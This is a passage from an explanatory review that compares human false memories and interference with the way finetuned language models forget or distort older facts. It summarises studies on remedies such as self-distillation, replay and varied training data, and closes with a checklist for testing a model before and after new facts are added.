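The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who brought the idea of the schema into memory research, described such errors in *Remembering* (1932). He asked English readers to read a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", twice and write it down from memory 15 minutes later. Some wrote it again after days, months or years. The retellings grew shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and many readers left out the ghosts or explained them away. Bartlett gave examples but no statistics, and because he had the same people retell the story several times,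 some changes may have built on their own earlier versions.

William Brewer and James Treyens ran a more controlled test in 1981. Students waited for about 35 seconds in what they took to be a graduate student's office, then went to another room and wrote down everything they could remember seeing. The office had a desk and a chair, a few odd objects such as a skull, and no books. Of 30 students, 29 remembered the desk and chair and only eight remembered the skull. Nine listed books, though some of them may have been guessing, which a written list can't rule out.

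Word lists make such errors easier to count. In 1959 James Deese read people lists of 12 words associated with one missing word. The list for "sleep" had words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". Depending on the list, between 0% and 44% of people wrote down the missing word. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) revived the method with lists chosen to produce many errors. People recalled the missing word 40% of the time in the first experiment and 55% in the second, which used longer lists. The second experiment also had a recognition test, in which people judged whether a word had been on a list. They accepted the missing word 72% of the time, or 81% if they had first tried to recall the list. The acceptance rates were similar for words they had heard, but only 11% for words from lists they had not heard.

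False recall rates depend heavily on the word list. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* and found that the lists for "sleep" and "window" each led at least 60% of people to falsely recall that word, compared with 10% for "king".

There are two main explanations. One is that hearing "bed" and "rest" also activates "sleep" in memory, and people later mistake that activation for having heard the word. The other is that people store both the exact words and the gist of a list, and "sleep" fits the gist. Neither explanation requires a schema as rich as the one people have for an office. But van Kesteren and Meeter (2020), in *How to optimize knowledge construction in the brain*, note that patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, an area that helps connect new information to schemas, do not make these errors. That suggests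 word-list errors and schema-based errors share some mechanisms.

People's opinions can have a similar effect on what they remember of the news. In *False memories for true and false vaccination information*, Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022) showed 817 unvaccinated adults a made-up headline about COVID-19 vaccines and asked whether they remembered the events. Among those who were for or against the vaccines, 15.7% said they remembered the events when the headline fitted their opinion, compared with 7.3% when it did not. This comparison was an extra analysis. The planned analyses treated favourable and unfavourable headlines separately, and the effect was significant only for the favourable ones.

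### When later learning changes an earlier memory

Psychologists call the effect of earlier memories on new ones proactive interference. Straube (2012), in *An overview of the neuro-cognitive processes … of true and false memories*, contrasts this with retroactive interference, in which new information changes old memories.

The classic test of retroactive interference uses pairs of words. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had people learn to answer each of eight nonsense syllables with an adjective, then learn a different adjective for each syllable. After 20 rounds on the second list, people could still recall about half of the first. Thirty years later, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a small neural network a similar task. Its recall of the first list fell almost to zero before it had learned much of the second, which they named catastrophic interference. The small transformer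 that Zucchet and colleagues trained on invented biographies behaved in much the same way.

In the misinformation effect, information people receive after an event changes their memory of it. In a 1974 study, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, asked another 50 the same question with "smashed into" in place of "hit", and asked the remaining 50 nothing about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 students in the "smashed into" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group that wasn't asked about speed.

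| Effect | Source of the error | What becomes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema error | General knowledge | Memory of a new experience | Books in the office |
| Misinformation effect | Later information about the same event | Memory of the event | Broken glass in the film |
| Retroactive interference | Later learning of similar material | Something learned earlier | The first list of word pairs |
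| Forgetting after finetuning | New facts | Older facts, mostly similar ones | Milan in Greece |

Teaching a model that the World Meteorological Organization has moved to Nairobi partly resembles the misinformation effect, because the new text directly contradicts an older memory. In this case, though, the training is meant to change that memory. The unwanted damage to facts about other agencies is closer to retroactive interference, because the new text isn't about those agencies.

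Van Kesteren and Meeter describe a study of people whose result is the closest to a finetuned model putting a new fact in the wrong answer. People learned two lists on separate occasions, and when they later tried to recall the first, they included items from the second. This happened mainly when they were briefly reminded of the first list before learning the second. The reminder probably brought the old memory back while the new one was forming, so the two merged. Finetuning can cause this kind of error without a reminder, because every training step changes weights that also hold older facts.

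### Fast and slow learning in the brain

If networks lose old knowledge so easily, why don't people? James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an answer in 1995, known as complementary learning systems theory. They argued that the brain has two memory systems that learn at different speeds:

- The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can store an episode after a single experience. It gives similar episodes very different patterns of activity, so storing one does little harm to another.
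- The neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, learns general knowledge slowly. It gives similar things similar patterns, which lets a person apply what they know about robins to a bird they have never seen.

The hippocampus then reactivates recent episodes, partly during sleep, so the neocortex is exposed to them many times, mixed with older ones. This interleaving lets the neocortex adjust its connections to fit both.

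The theory's best-known example is a network that knows about several birds and then has to learn about penguins. A toy version with made-up numbers shows how it works. Suppose a positive score means that a bird can fly, and the network gives robins a score of +1. Penguins have an overlap of 0.6 with robins, so before learning anything about them the network gives them +0.6 and assumes that they fly. If it then trains on the penguin alone until the penguin's score is right,

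change in the robin's score = overlap × (target for the new bird − its current score)

The target for the penguin is −1, so the robin's score changes by 0.6 × (−1 − 0.6) = −0.96 and ends at 0.04, which barely indicates whether robins fly. If training instead alternates between the two birds, the network can reach exactly +1 for the robin and −1 for the penguin, because it learns to rely on the features that differ between them.

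The same overlap therefore produces both kinds of error. It leads the network to predict that penguins fly before it has been trained on them, which is like a schema error. It also causes training on penguins alone to damage what the network had learned about robins.

New information that fits existing knowledge can be learned with less care. A cardinal with the same overlap also starts at +0.6, but its target is +1. Learning it raises the robin's score by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the robin is still classed as able to fly. McClelland added this point to the theory in 2013, with simulations in which a network quickly learned new items that fitted what it had already learned, and forgot little of the earlier material.

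He was responding to a 2007 experiment from Richard Morris's laboratory. Rats spent weeks learning where in an arena to dig for each of six flavours of food. They then learned the places for two new flavours in a single trial each. When the researchers removed the hippocampus two days later, the rats still remembered the new places. Their memories had stopped depending on the hippocampus much sooner than the original theory would have predicted.

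People also learn faster when new information fits a schema, though the benefit depends on the test. In van Kesteren, Rijpkema and colleagues' *Consolidation Differentially Modulates Schema Effects on Memory for Items and Associations* (2013), students memorised 200 combinations of a visual pattern, the name of an object and a piece of fabric they could feel but not see. Half the combinations made sense, such as a leather jacket, and half did not, such as a lace umbrella. Students matched patterns to objects better when the combination made sense, whether they were tested immediately or after 20 or 48 hours. They also recognised the patterns themselves better when the combination made sense, but only after a delay. The delay included at least one night's sleep, so the result fits the idea that the brain keeps connecting new memories to old knowledge after learning ends.

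Researchers still disagree about much of this, including how long memories depend on the hippocampus. Van Kesteren and Meeter describe one view that memories eventually stop needing it, and another that memories always need it if they keep their details of time and place.

### Similarity and surprise

Ordinary finetuning resembles training the network on penguins alone. It puts new facts into weights with overlapping representations, usually without also training on the old ones. The theory would therefore predict the most damage to facts similar to the new ones, and the experiments on key overlap found this pattern for invented place names.

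People also tend to falsely remember things that are similar to what they learned. They falsely recall "sleep", which is close in meaning to every word on the list they studied, far more often than they recall random words.

However, surprise has a different effect in models and people. Texts with improbable key words caused the most priming in models, whereas people making schema errors add details they would expect to find. The toy network suggests a partial explanation. Learning about the penguin changed the robin's score four times as much as learning about the cardinal did, because the network's first answer for the penguin was so far off. If the neocortex learns in a similar way, people would be open to the same damage, and the hippocampus would protect them by holding the surprising fact until the neocortex has absorbed it gradually. But none of the human experiments checked whether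 a surprising detail, such as the skull, later turned up in answers about other offices.

Although expectations distort people's memories toward what they expect, surprise can help them remember accurately. Greene and colleagues cite experiments in which people remembered information better when it fit or contradicted a schema than when it was unrelated to the schema.

A fact can be of a familiar kind and still be hard to predict. "Bergadena is in Greece" resembles thousands of facts the model already holds, but none of them suggests that Bergadena is in Greece. In the theory's terms, this fact is closer to the penguin than to the cardinal, which would explain why such ordinary-looking facts did so much harm.

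Schema errors in people also involve a different type of memory. They are mostly about particular experiences, such as what was in a room, and Straube notes that researchers think general knowledge is less prone to distortion. Finetuned models, by contrast, lose general facts that they had previously given correctly every time. A person who hears of a new town in Greece does not normally forget where Milan is, but none of the human experiments above tested such long-known facts. In Barnes and Underwood's experiment, people had learned the first word pairs only minutes before they saw the second list.

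### The same ranking taught to people and models

The most direct comparison gave people and finetuned models the same facts to learn. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, took five famous Americans (Einstein, Elvis Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy) and ranked them by an invented ability at chess. Learners saw only true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", always with the two names in the same order. After each answer, they found out whether they were right.

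The test then covered every pair in both orders. Some questions reversed a statement the learner had seen. Others required combining several statements, for instance to compare the first person with the third.

The team recruited 72 people and analysed the 54 who had learned the statements well. They also used LoRA to finetune three open models with 67 to 70 billion parameters. Half of the rankings had Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and the other half reversed the order.

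| | People | Finetuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitions needed to pass 90% on the taught statements | 10 | 35 |
| Final accuracy on the taught statements | 97% | 100% |
| Test accuracy, Einstein above Presley | 90.4% | 78.5% |
| Test accuracy, Presley above Einstein | 85.8% | 72.8% |

The models remembered the statements perfectly but did much worse on inferences from them. They scored at chance on reversed statements, so a model that had learned how Lincoln compares with Einstein could only guess how Einstein compares with Lincoln. People did well on every type of question.

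The unexpected ranking lowered scores by similar amounts, 4.6 points in people and 5.8 in the models, but this effect of prior expectations was statistically reliable only in the models. The human sample was much smaller and its scores varied more, and Han and McClelland write that a larger one would be needed to settle whether people show the effect too. They also excluded people who failed to learn the statements, which removed more people with the unexpected ranking (11 of 36) than with the expected one (7 of 36). The experiment therefore shows that expectations can distort what a finetuned model learns, much as a schema would, but it does not show that people are less susceptible.

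The difference in reasoning from the new facts is much larger, and the participants' reports suggest why. Of the 54 people, 37 said that during the test they mostly had a full ranking in mind. These 37 scored about 10 points higher than the rest and answered faster. They had apparently recalled earlier statements while learning and put them in order, though nobody had told them to build a ranking.

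The same three models did better with all the taught statements in the prompt than after finetuning, though still worse than people. When the prompt instead gave the ranking as a single line, Llama 3.1 70B got almost every question right. Han and McClelland suggest that human learning is more like a language model with a separate memory store that it can search and add to than like finetuning. The three models are from 2023 and 2024, so current models that reason at length might work out the ranking from statements in the prompt.

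The test did not include anything the learners already knew about the five people, so it provides no evidence about forgetting. It does provide evidence about whether a learner can infer what follows from a new fact, which was also the weak point of the edited models that Cohen and colleagues tested.

### Word lists in a prompt

Most other comparisons don't change the model's weights. Several put a word list in the prompt and then test whether the model can identify the words on it. The list is still in the prompt when the model answers, so the fairest human comparison might be with someone who can still see the list.

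*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 12 lists and repeated the test with 30 versions of the prompt. The table shows the share of words that people or models wrongly said had been on a list.

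| Who was tested | Source | Missing theme word | Other new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Roediger and McDermott | 72–81% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | Cao and colleagues | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | Cao and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | De Langis and colleagues | 20.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | De Langis and colleagues | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | De Langis and colleagues | 1.1% | 0% |
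| Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2 72B | De Langis and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | De Langis and colleagues | 31.7% | 32.8% |

Cao and colleagues found an effect in GPT-4.1 that has the same direction as the effect in people but is much smaller. The theme word raised the model's error rate by only 6 percentage points, compared with 60 or more in people, although they call the result "highly consistent" with the human effect. De Langis and colleagues conclude that larger models are not susceptible. Results varied among their smaller models, and Qwen2 7B made as many errors on unrelated words as on theme words, so its errors had nothing to do with the theme. Overall, the results show a weak effect in a few models and none in most.

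Another experiment by Cao and colleagues gives better evidence of confusion among similar items. They gave GPT-4.1 a long list of facts that placed invented objects in invented locations, with each object in between 1 and 20 locations. The test mixed true pairs with false ones that recombined names from the list. The model accepted 16.9% of the false pairs when each name appeared in one fact, and 52.5% when each appeared in 20. It recognised nearly all the true pairs in both cases. The length of the prompt can't explain the difference, because the team mixed the different kinds of fact at random throughout the list and the test. People also find it harder to judge a fact when they have learned many others about the same person or place, which psychologists call the fan effect.

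### False recall from similarity of meaning

Some researchers argue that these errors don't require a brain. In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), Barman, Starenky and colleagues used a set of embeddings as the memory. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and search systems use them to find texts with similar meanings. The team embedded the words from 24 of the word lists and counted a word as "remembered" if its cosine similarity to the studied words was above a threshold. They set the threshold just high enough to reject every unrelated word. It still accepted 58.3% of the missing theme words, which they compare with a human rate of about 55%.

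The match is weaker than it looks. The 55% is how often people wrote down the missing theme word unprompted. A recognition test, which asks whether a given word was on the list, is the better comparison, and there people wrongly accepted the theme word 72–81% of the time. The 58.3% is 14 of 24 theme words, so one word more or less would change it by about 4 points. A second system with different embeddings accepted only 20.8% of the theme words.

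The team also simulated forgetting over 30 days. In people, the share of facts remembered after a time t falls roughly in proportion to t to the power −b, with b near 0.5. In the simulation, b was 0.009 when the stored facts had no competitors and 0.46 with 10,000 competing texts. Each doubling of the time therefore reduces the share remembered by less than 1% without competitors and by 27% with them. This clearly shows that competition can drive forgetting. The agreement with people is less impressive, because the team had built in a gradual loss of strength over time, with an exponent of 0.5 taken from earlier work.

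A follow-up, *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), argues that such errors are unavoidable in any memory that organises items by meaning and accepts those that score above a threshold. The proof about false recall is short. Suppose every studied word scores at least m above the threshold τ, and the theme word lies within a distance δ of some weighted average of the studied words. Its score is then close to the same average of their scores:

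score of the theme word ≥ τ + m − δ

If δ is smaller than m, the system also accepts the theme word. For example, if three studied words score 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90 and the theme word is exactly their average, the theme word scores 0.88. Any threshold low enough to accept all three studied words accepts it too.

The proof covers systems that decide by a single similarity score, and a language model can do more than that. When the team put the lists in the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, it accepted none of the theme words. The team argues that the model's internal representations still place the theme words among the studied ones, but that the model overrides this by checking the list. If that's right, similarity of meaning alone doesn't determine whether a model makes the error. The fit is imperfect even for the embeddings. The paper reports that all 24 theme words met the proof's condition, but the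 system accepted only 14.

One result in the same paper does concern facts in a model's weights. Barman and colleagues put 14,267 factual questions to Qwen2.5-7B and grouped the questions by how many others were close in meaning.

| Close neighbours | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 100% |
| 50–200 | 25.7% |
| 200–500 | 17.0% |
| More than 1,000 | 11.3% |

Interference among similar facts would produce this result. So would a tendency for the questions with many neighbours to be about more obscure people and works, which rarely appeared in the pretraining data. The experiment did not add any facts to the model, so the table can't show whether learning one fact harms recall of its neighbours.

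### Forgetting and misremembering

In October 2026, Leong, Tomlin and Linzen compared people with models that had a deliberately limited memory (*Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators*). They invented a fabric, a fruit, a martial art and an astronomical object, and wrote a short passage about each. After hearing a passage once, 201 adults answered questions that each asked which of four statements were true. In one version, a second paragraph gave the same kinds of facts about a similar thing, such as another fabric.

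People got 46.7% of the questions exactly right. The extra paragraph lowered their accuracy by 5.2 points, a small case of retroactive interference, mainly because they accepted more false statements (14.4% instead of 10.9%). The false statements used details from neither paragraph, so people were not simply mixing up the two fabrics. They seem to have become less certain about what they had heard, and to have accepted more of what sounded plausible.

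The team tested 27 models on transcripts of the same passages. With the full text in the prompt, the models were far more accurate than people. To limit the models' memory, the researchers had them answer from brief notes they had kept, such as a 60-word summary or four statements. Some of the limited models matched people's overall accuracy, and some lost about as much accuracy as people did from the extra paragraph. But they made different mistakes, which Leong and colleagues sum up as "models forget; humans misremember". Apart from the smallest, the models rarely accepted false statements. They failed to choose true ones, or answered "none of the above" when one was correct. No model had trouble with the same questions as people did.

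The contrast probably depends on where the memory is stored. A model that answers from notes can detect that a detail is missing from them, but a finetuned model has no such record. Pletenev and colleagues and Becker and colleagues found that finetuning on unfamiliar facts makes models guess where they used to decline. When such a model puts Milan in Greece, it misremembers much as the listeners did. Nobody has yet given people and finetuned models the same new facts and compared which older facts each then misremembers.

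## How can finetuning add facts with less damage?

Developers who need new facts in a model's weights can reduce the damage from finetuning by also keeping the model's outputs close to what they were before, and by using training text that presents each fact in many different ways. If a developer only wants to change how the model answers, keeping it from learning new facts can protect the old ones.

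### Learning a format without the facts

Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on their usual mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts, but let only some of its weights change.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward, output matrix only | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward, input matrices only | 24.2% | 88.3% |
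| All feed-forward | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Everything, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

The model still learned the question format when finetuning changed only the attention weights. It answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly, compared with 99.0% when finetuning could change all the weights.

In this table, the more new facts the model learned, the more old ones it lost. Freezing therefore seems to reduce forgetting by keeping the model from learning the new facts, whichever weights are frozen. Results from the two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, fit this. Both could still learn new facts through their attention weights, and forgetting stopped only when the team trained just one attention matrix. A developer who freezes weights to prevent forgetting should therefore check that the model has not learned the new facts.

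### Self-distillation

To teach new facts while keeping old ones, the same team used self-distillation, which penalizes a model for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. It has three steps:

1. Train the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a copy, called the teacher, and leave it unchanged from then on.
3. Continue training on known and new facts together, with the penalty added to the usual loss.

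total loss = usual loss + λ × τ² × average over tokens of KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature τ divides the logits before they become probabilities, and a value below 1 gives the leading candidates more weight. The team used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

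A model can learn a new answer despite the penalty. Suppose the teacher has no information about Bergadena and gives Italy a probability of 0.5, Spain 0.4 and Greece 0.1. The training answer is Greece, and ordinary finetuning would push its probability close to 1. If λ and τ are both 1, the total loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the training answer and the teacher's probabilities, which gives Greece 0.55, Italy 0.25 and Spain 0.20. The model now answers Greece, but training doesn't push Italy's probability close to zero, so it disturbs what the model knows about Milan less.

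In the experiment, accuracy on held-out known facts fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 points in ordinary finetuning. The model learned nearly as many new facts as it did with ordinary finetuning. In the two larger models, self-distillation kept accuracy on held-out facts at about 95%, compared with 85–86% without it. The gain was larger for MaybeKnown facts, where accuracy was 62–65% instead of 45–49%.

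A teacher copied before any finetuning slowed the learning of new facts and gave the lowest held-out accuracy, perhaps because it had not yet learned the question format. Among teachers copied after the first epoch, later copies protected old facts less well.

### Why penalties on the weights do worse

To protect knowledge, older methods limit how the weights change. Weight decay shrinks all the weights towards zero. A distance penalty keeps them near a saved copy. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) also keeps them near their old values, but penalizes changes more heavily in the weights that matter most for old knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tried several settings of most of these methods, and the table shows the best result for each.

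| Method | Held-out known facts correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Distance penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

The team argues that a penalty on the weights limits the size of an update regardless of how it changes the answers. They think interference raises the scores of competing answers, and that self-distillation restrains those scores directly. A test with 10,000 city-like place names supports this. When the distillation penalty covered only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, the loss of known facts fell from about 10 points to 3, as it did with the full vocabulary. Penalizing 76 random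 tokens instead made no difference.

*MixSD* (2026), which tests a different training method, also found that the size of an update barely predicts how much general ability a model loses. Across about 40 saved versions of each of three models, the total change in the weights had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.34 with the loss. The correlation was higher (0.56 to 0.82) for a measure of how concentrated the change was in the weights that most affected the model's predictions.

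EWC is supposed to protect those weights, so its weak result is surprising. It may have done poorly because it has to estimate which weights they are. *MixSD* made this estimate from the same benchmarks that it used to measure the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had no access to the pretraining data, so they used a sample of known facts.

### A test on ordinary instructions

Kaplan and colleagues also finetuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies in which facts appear only incidentally. They measured factual accuracy on 229 questions that the model had known well. A larger model judged the quality of the smaller model's replies to 200 other instructions by comparing them with reference answers.

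| Method | Replies preferred | Known facts correct | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Ordinary finetuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 points |

The team emphasises the fall from the peak, which was 7.4 points for ordinary finetuning, 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. The peak is the highest score any of the three runs reached at any epoch, so it probably includes some luck. Measured from the start, the drop under ordinary finetuning was only about six of the 229 questions. Both remedies still did better than ordinary finetuning, and self-distillation did so without making the replies worse.

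### Replaying what the model should keep

In these experiments, self-distillation applies its penalty only to the finetuning examples. Replay adds other training material, chosen to represent what the model should keep. Developers rarely have a model's original pretraining data, but they may not need it. When Marek and colleagues finetuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, a KL penalty on text the model had generated itself was as effective at preventing forgetting as the same penalty on real pretraining data.

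They then taught Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary next-token training on another model's pretraining data increased forgetting, possibly because the model then had to learn a second unfamiliar body of text.

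Replay also allows faster training with little forgetting. Low learning rates reduce forgetting but need many more steps, whereas Marek and colleagues could use a high learning rate when they added replay. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Kotha and Liang found that replaying general text can also help a model learn the new material, raising data efficiency by a factor of up to 2.06.

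*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* gives a theoretical reason to prefer replay to weight penalties. In its simplified one-layer transformer, a weight penalty changes how fast the model forgets but not where training ends up, while even a small share of replay changes the end point. The paper also proposes generating the replay text by having the original model continue the pieces of new text that most influence the model's predictions. This is meant to make the replay cover old facts that share words with the new ones.

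The choice of replay text can matter a lot. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, finetuned three models of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers about either energy and engineering or recent biomedical articles. They applied the same KL penalty to different texts, except in the fourth row of the table, where the model trained directly on the dataset's answers. General loss is the average drop in score across five tests of instruction following, maths, reasoning, code and knowledge.

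| Text replayed | General loss | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 points | 15.2 points |
| The new training answers | 20.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Text generated from the opening marker | 9.2 points | 15.6 points |
| General instructions, a dataset's answers | 7.5 points | 15.7 points |
| General instructions, the model's own answers | 2.4 points | 15.5 points |

The best method adds only one step before training, in which the model answers 9,600 general instructions. LoRA without replay lost 13.7 points and gained only 5.1 on the new facts.

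The method in the second row closely resembles that of Kaplan and colleagues but helped much less, and most of the gap is probably due to differences in what the two teams tested. Kaplan and colleagues asked about old facts in the same format as the training questions. Shi and colleagues asked for letters, solutions to maths problems and programs, which look nothing like short factual answers. A penalty seems to protect mainly what resembles the text it is applied to, so a developer worried about neighbouring facts should include questions about them in the replay.

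The 28-point loss also doesn't measure factual forgetting. Much of it came from a change in style, as typical replies to the instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. None of the five tests checks whether the model still knows individual facts it knew before finetuning.

### Teaching twenty facts in a row

Each new update can also damage the facts that earlier updates taught. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, training a new LoRA module for each fact and merging it into the weights before starting the next. In one version, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples that reworded the fact, asked about it, stated one of its consequences or contrasted it with the ordinary rule it contradicts.

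The difference was already clear after training on a single fact. Models trained on repeated statements scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, so they could often recite the fact without being able to use it. With varied examples, the gap was 3 or 4 points. Eight times as much repetition did not consistently improve scores on questions that required using the fact.

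After training the model on the twentieth fact, the team tested it on the first nineteen with new questions. Under strict grading, the model got 1% right when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

Another experiment suggests that varied examples don't help by storing each fact more firmly. The team taught the model one fact and then ten others, choosing the type of training separately for the first fact and the later ones. They repeated this with 24 different first facts. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after all eleven had been taught.

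| Training for the first fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples to teach the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Using them to teach the first fact changed accuracy on it by −2.4 points, which could easily be chance (−9.2 to 4.1). So whether the model remembers a fact depends mostly on how the developer teaches the facts that come after it, and teaching the fact itself well isn't enough to protect it.

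Varied examples may do less harm partly because they produce smaller updates. Training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and the experiment did not control for this difference.

Many of the lost facts left a trace. In the 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original rise in the log-probability of the fact's statement remained. Of the model's wrong answers, 69% contained something from a later fact. The remaining rise is weaker evidence of a trace than it looks, because the team tracked only one statement per fact, and training on other invented facts might also make such statements more probable.

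Keeping the updates separate did not help. The team added a penalty, known as O-LoRA, that pushes each new LoRA module to use different directions in the weights from earlier ones. It reduced the overlap between modules from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to count as an improvement. The modules barely overlapped even without the penalty, so there was little overlap to remove.

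All these figures measure the loss of facts the team had injected, not facts from pretraining. The closest evidence on older abilities is a 100-question test of maths, general knowledge and following a format. The average score fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty updates with varied examples, so variety does not prevent damage to older abilities.

*Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) found that models forgot injected facts more after training on further facts than after other kinds of training. Standard replay methods did not restore the forgotten facts well. Mixing random word sequences or general text into the training worked better.

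### The kind of task

The format of the training examples also affects how much a model learns from them. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) turned each of 126 facts about events in 2024 into four exercises. They finetuned models on one kind of exercise at a time, then asked newly worded questions about the facts.

| Training exercise | New facts answered correctly |
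|---|---|
| Answering a question | 48% |
| Filling in a blank | 32% |
| Converting text to a structured data format | 20% |
| Translating from French | 17% |

Most of the models got 5–10% right before training, so translation taught them very little. Jan and colleagues attribute the difference to how deeply each exercise makes the model process the content. A simpler explanation is that the test consisted of questions, which favored models trained on questions. Those models scored 45–61% on direct questions but only 21–30% when they had to apply a fact. The study measured only new facts, so it doesn't show which exercise does the least harm to old ones.

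For a developer who wants a model to translate documents without absorbing their contents, the low score may be welcome.

### Training on the model's own answers

Ordinary finetuning trains a model to imitate answers from another source. In on-policy training, the model writes its own answer, and training then corrects it token by token. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used the same model as both student and teacher, but gave the teacher the relevant material in its prompt. They call this self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues use the same name for their method, but their teacher doesn't have the new information.

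Researchers taught Qwen2.5 7B about natural disasters that happened in 2025, using Wikipedia articles. On-policy training gave 89% fully correct answers, compared with 80% for supervised finetuning (SFT) and 9% for continued pretraining on the articles. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98%, 80% and 7%. On-policy training took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long.

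Shenfeld and colleagues did not report forgetting for this experiment. When they taught the model skills such as using software tools, on-policy training preserved its other abilities better than SFT did. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found the same on a coding task, even when SFT used answers from the same teacher.

On-policy training doesn't always help, though. *MixSD* taught invented facts to three Qwen3 models and measured their average score on five tests of maths, code and general knowledge.

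| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| SFT | 14.3% | 43.2% | 46.1% |
| On-policy | 5.1% | 60.6% | 61.8% |
| Mixed answers | 40.3% | 77.5% | 72.4% |

In the smallest model, on-policy training did more damage than SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that their method did worse than SFT in a 3-billion-parameter model learning to answer science questions. They think small models use the material in the prompt too poorly to act as teachers.

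The last row shows the paper's own method. For each token of a training answer, it chooses at random whether to use the model with the new fact in its prompt or the model without it. With equal chances of each, the models still learned 89–97% of the new facts. These answers contain far fewer words to which the model assigns very low probability. Stepping-stone rewriting, described earlier, reduces priming in a similar way.

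In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment with twenty facts, on-policy training preserved 27–31% accuracy on earlier facts, compared with 13% when the same teacher wrote all its answers in advance. SFT on varied examples did better than both, preserving 46%.

### A check before and after training

None of these methods removes the risk, so a developer should test the model before and after adding facts. For the invented move of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the test could include these questions.

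| Group | Example | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| New fact, in wording kept out of training | Where would you go to visit the WMO's head office? | Geneva |
| Implied fact | Which currency is used where the WMO is based? | Swiss franc |
| Same subject, unchanged | Which larger organisation does the WMO belong to? | Anything but the United Nations |
| Neighbour | Where is the World Health Organization based? | Any city but Geneva |
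| Distant control | Who wrote *Don Quixote*? | Anyone but Cervantes |
| No answer exists | Where is the International Fog Bureau based? | Any city |
| General task | Write a friend a letter about voting | A single sentence |

Choosing the neighbours takes the most thought. Other United Nations agencies and other organisations in Geneva are obvious candidates. The developer should also add the subjects whose internal representations are closest to the WMO's, which a program can find before training. Some neighbours should be facts that the model gets right only sometimes, because these are the easiest to lose.

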